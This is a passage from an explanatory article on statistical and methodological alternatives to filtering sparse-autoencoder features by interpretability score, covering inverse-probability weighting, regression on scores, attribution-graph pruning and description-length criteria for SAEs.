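The effective sample size for the 650 kept features is about 533, a modest loss. If only 1% of complex features had passed, the three that did would each have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 32. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of hospital blood tests, gives a real example. For one heart marker, weighting reduced 4,608 measured cases to an effective sample size of 1,363 and raised the estimated rate of positive results from 8.0% to 11.1%. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the rate to 8.6%, so most of the correction had come from a small number of cases.

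In medicine, researchers often lack the information about excluded people that they need to calculate the weights, according to *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*. SAE researchers can usually still study the rejected features, because these remain in the file. In the example, they could study all 650 features that passed and a random tenth of the 350 that failed, giving each of those 35 a weight of 10. They would set the selection probabilities themselves, so they wouldn't have to decide in advance which features are complex, and every group would have some chance of selection. This would give 32% on average and require studying 35 more features.

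### Keeping the score as a variable

A study can also use the interpretability score without dividing features into passes and failures. For example, *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested whether features that stop firing are less interpretable than those that keep firing. The researchers compared the average scores of the two groups, and of a random control group, at four depths in the model. The averages were similar and often within each other's error bars, so low interpretability doesn't seem to distinguish the features that stop firing.

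To ask whether low-scoring features matter less to the model, a researcher could fit

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_i + \beta_2 \log p_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the damage from ablating feature $i$, $S_i$ its score, $p_i$ its firing frequency and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Including frequency is important because the baseline of some scores, such as SAEBench's, changes with it. The slope $\beta_1$ uses every feature, and those with scores of 0.69 and 0.71 count as nearly the same instead of as opposites.

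Random error in the score will make the slope look too flat. In the simplest case, where the score is the only predictor, the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the score's reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of 0.18 for detection across draws in Pythia, which would make a real relationship look less than a fifth as steep as it is. A flat line from a single draw is therefore weak evidence that interpretability and importance are unrelated. Averaging four draws would raise the reliability to about 0.47, if their errors are independent.

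### Selecting by what the study needs

Researchers who need features for a particular task can select them by performance and read the explanations afterwards. To find features that detect harmful requests, Smith and colleagues ranked features by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless prompts, then trained a classifier on the best ones. In an early version, one of the best features seemed to respond to question marks. It separated the two sets because of a flaw in the data: the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Filtering by interpretability score would not have removed this feature, because a question-mark feature is easy to explain. Reading the explanation after selection helped the researchers identify the flaw and correct the dataset.

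SAE features may not be the best tool even when they are selected by usefulness. About 20 features were enough to classify similar prompts almost perfectly, but they did noticeably worse on new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request). A classifier trained on the whole activation vector remained almost perfect on these new jailbreaks.

### Pruning by influence on the output

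*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to a single prompt. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. From this it builds a graph of how the model reached its answer. The nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder did not reconstruct.

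A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. Let $A$ be a table of the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs. The influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature P, 30% from feature Q and 10% from an error node, and P gets half of its input from feature R. Then R has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as Q, although it has no direct connection to the output. By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total.

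This calculation does not depend on whether anyone can explain the feature. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers kept a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. An interpretability filter might well have dropped it.

Pruned nodes also count as unexplained. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, and removing a node adds its contribution to the error. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

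| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of threshold arbitrary, but readers can see what is lost at each setting. Papers that filter an ordinary SAE could show this too, by reporting how much the squared error rises when they drop features. In the toy SAE from the first section, dropping the feature for nouns after "the" raises the error from 0.5 to 4.25. That increase measures how much less of the activation the remaining features explain.

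The graph still leaves parts of the model's computation unexplained. An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given. When the model picks answer B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

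The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name, and these don't appear in a graph of active features. Neither does a feature for a hidden behaviour that the prompt doesn't trigger. Finally, the paper's simplified diagrams show only selected parts of the pruned graphs, grouped by hand. The researchers deliberately didn't calculate completeness for these diagrams, so the selection can again favour readable features, with no measure of what is left out.

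### Description length

The remaining approach judges a whole SAE instead of its separate features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. Among SAEs that are accurate enough, the best is the one whose messages are shortest. If $L_0$ features are active on a token out of $D$ in total, and the strength of each takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

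$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because each active feature needs a name and a strength. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, since it captures only 93% of the variance.

The requirement of equal accuracy makes this relevant to filtering. Suppose a filter removes half of the 25,000 features and leaves 40 active per token. The message shrinks to about 824 bits, but it leaves out part of the activation. The shorter message would be an improvement only if the reconstruction were still accurate enough.

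Description length doesn't penalise a feature for having several triggers. Suppose the closing feature's three triggers each occur on 1% of tokens and never together. Encoding whether a single feature for all three is on takes an average of 0.19 bits per token, compared with 0.24 for three separate features. The single feature is therefore the shorter description, and it is just as accurate if the model uses one direction for all three cases. If the model uses three different directions, a single feature can't reconstruct them all accurately. Comparing length and accuracy addresses the sceptic's question about merged features without anyone having to read the examples.

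Description length also differs from sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two overlapping features that an SAE could replace with three exclusive ones: the first alone, the second alone, and both together. The replacement always lowers the average number of active features, but it can lengthen the description. If each original feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, the description grows slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If the two are instead active together 9% of the time, it shrinks to 0.60 bits, which makes the replacement worthwhile.

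The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAEs with the fewest active features learned something close to whole digits, and those with the most learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This result is sensible, but the problem is much simpler than interpreting a language model, and the researchers had to train many SAEs to find the best one.

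A short code is not necessarily easy to understand. The closing feature takes no more bits to encode than a "Thursday" feature that fires equally often, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to put each feature into words. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method offers a principled way to choose an SAE's width, but warns that SAE explanations in general may be ad hoc. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes the more basic objection that researchers ultimately want a short description of the model's computation, and that a short description of its activations or weights is only a proxy for that.

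### Choosing between the options

For a claim about proportions, a random sample of the rejected features is usually the best choice, because it needs few assumptions and the features are normally at hand. Weighting only the kept features is a fallback for when they aren't. The other options suit different aims:

| Option | Extra cost | What it assumes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting across cut-offs | Almost none | The score measures roughly the right thing | Any study that filters |
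| Stratified sampling, including rejected features | Some extra features to study | Group sizes are known | Estimating proportions, studying rare kinds |
| Frequency weighting | Almost none | Frequent features matter more | Describing what a user of the SAE will see |
| Inverse-probability weighting of kept features | Estimating the pass rates | Every group has some chance of passing, and kept features resemble dropped ones | Reanalysing a set that someone else filtered |
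| Score as a variable | Repeated scoring to reduce noise | The relationship has a simple form | Testing whether interpretability is linked to something else |
| Selecting by the quantity needed | Measuring it for many features | The measure carries over to new data | Steering, classification |
| Pruning by influence | A trained transcoder and one graph per prompt | The transcoder works much as the model does | Explaining a single output |
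| Description length | Training many SAEs | A short code reflects real structure | Choosing between SAEs |
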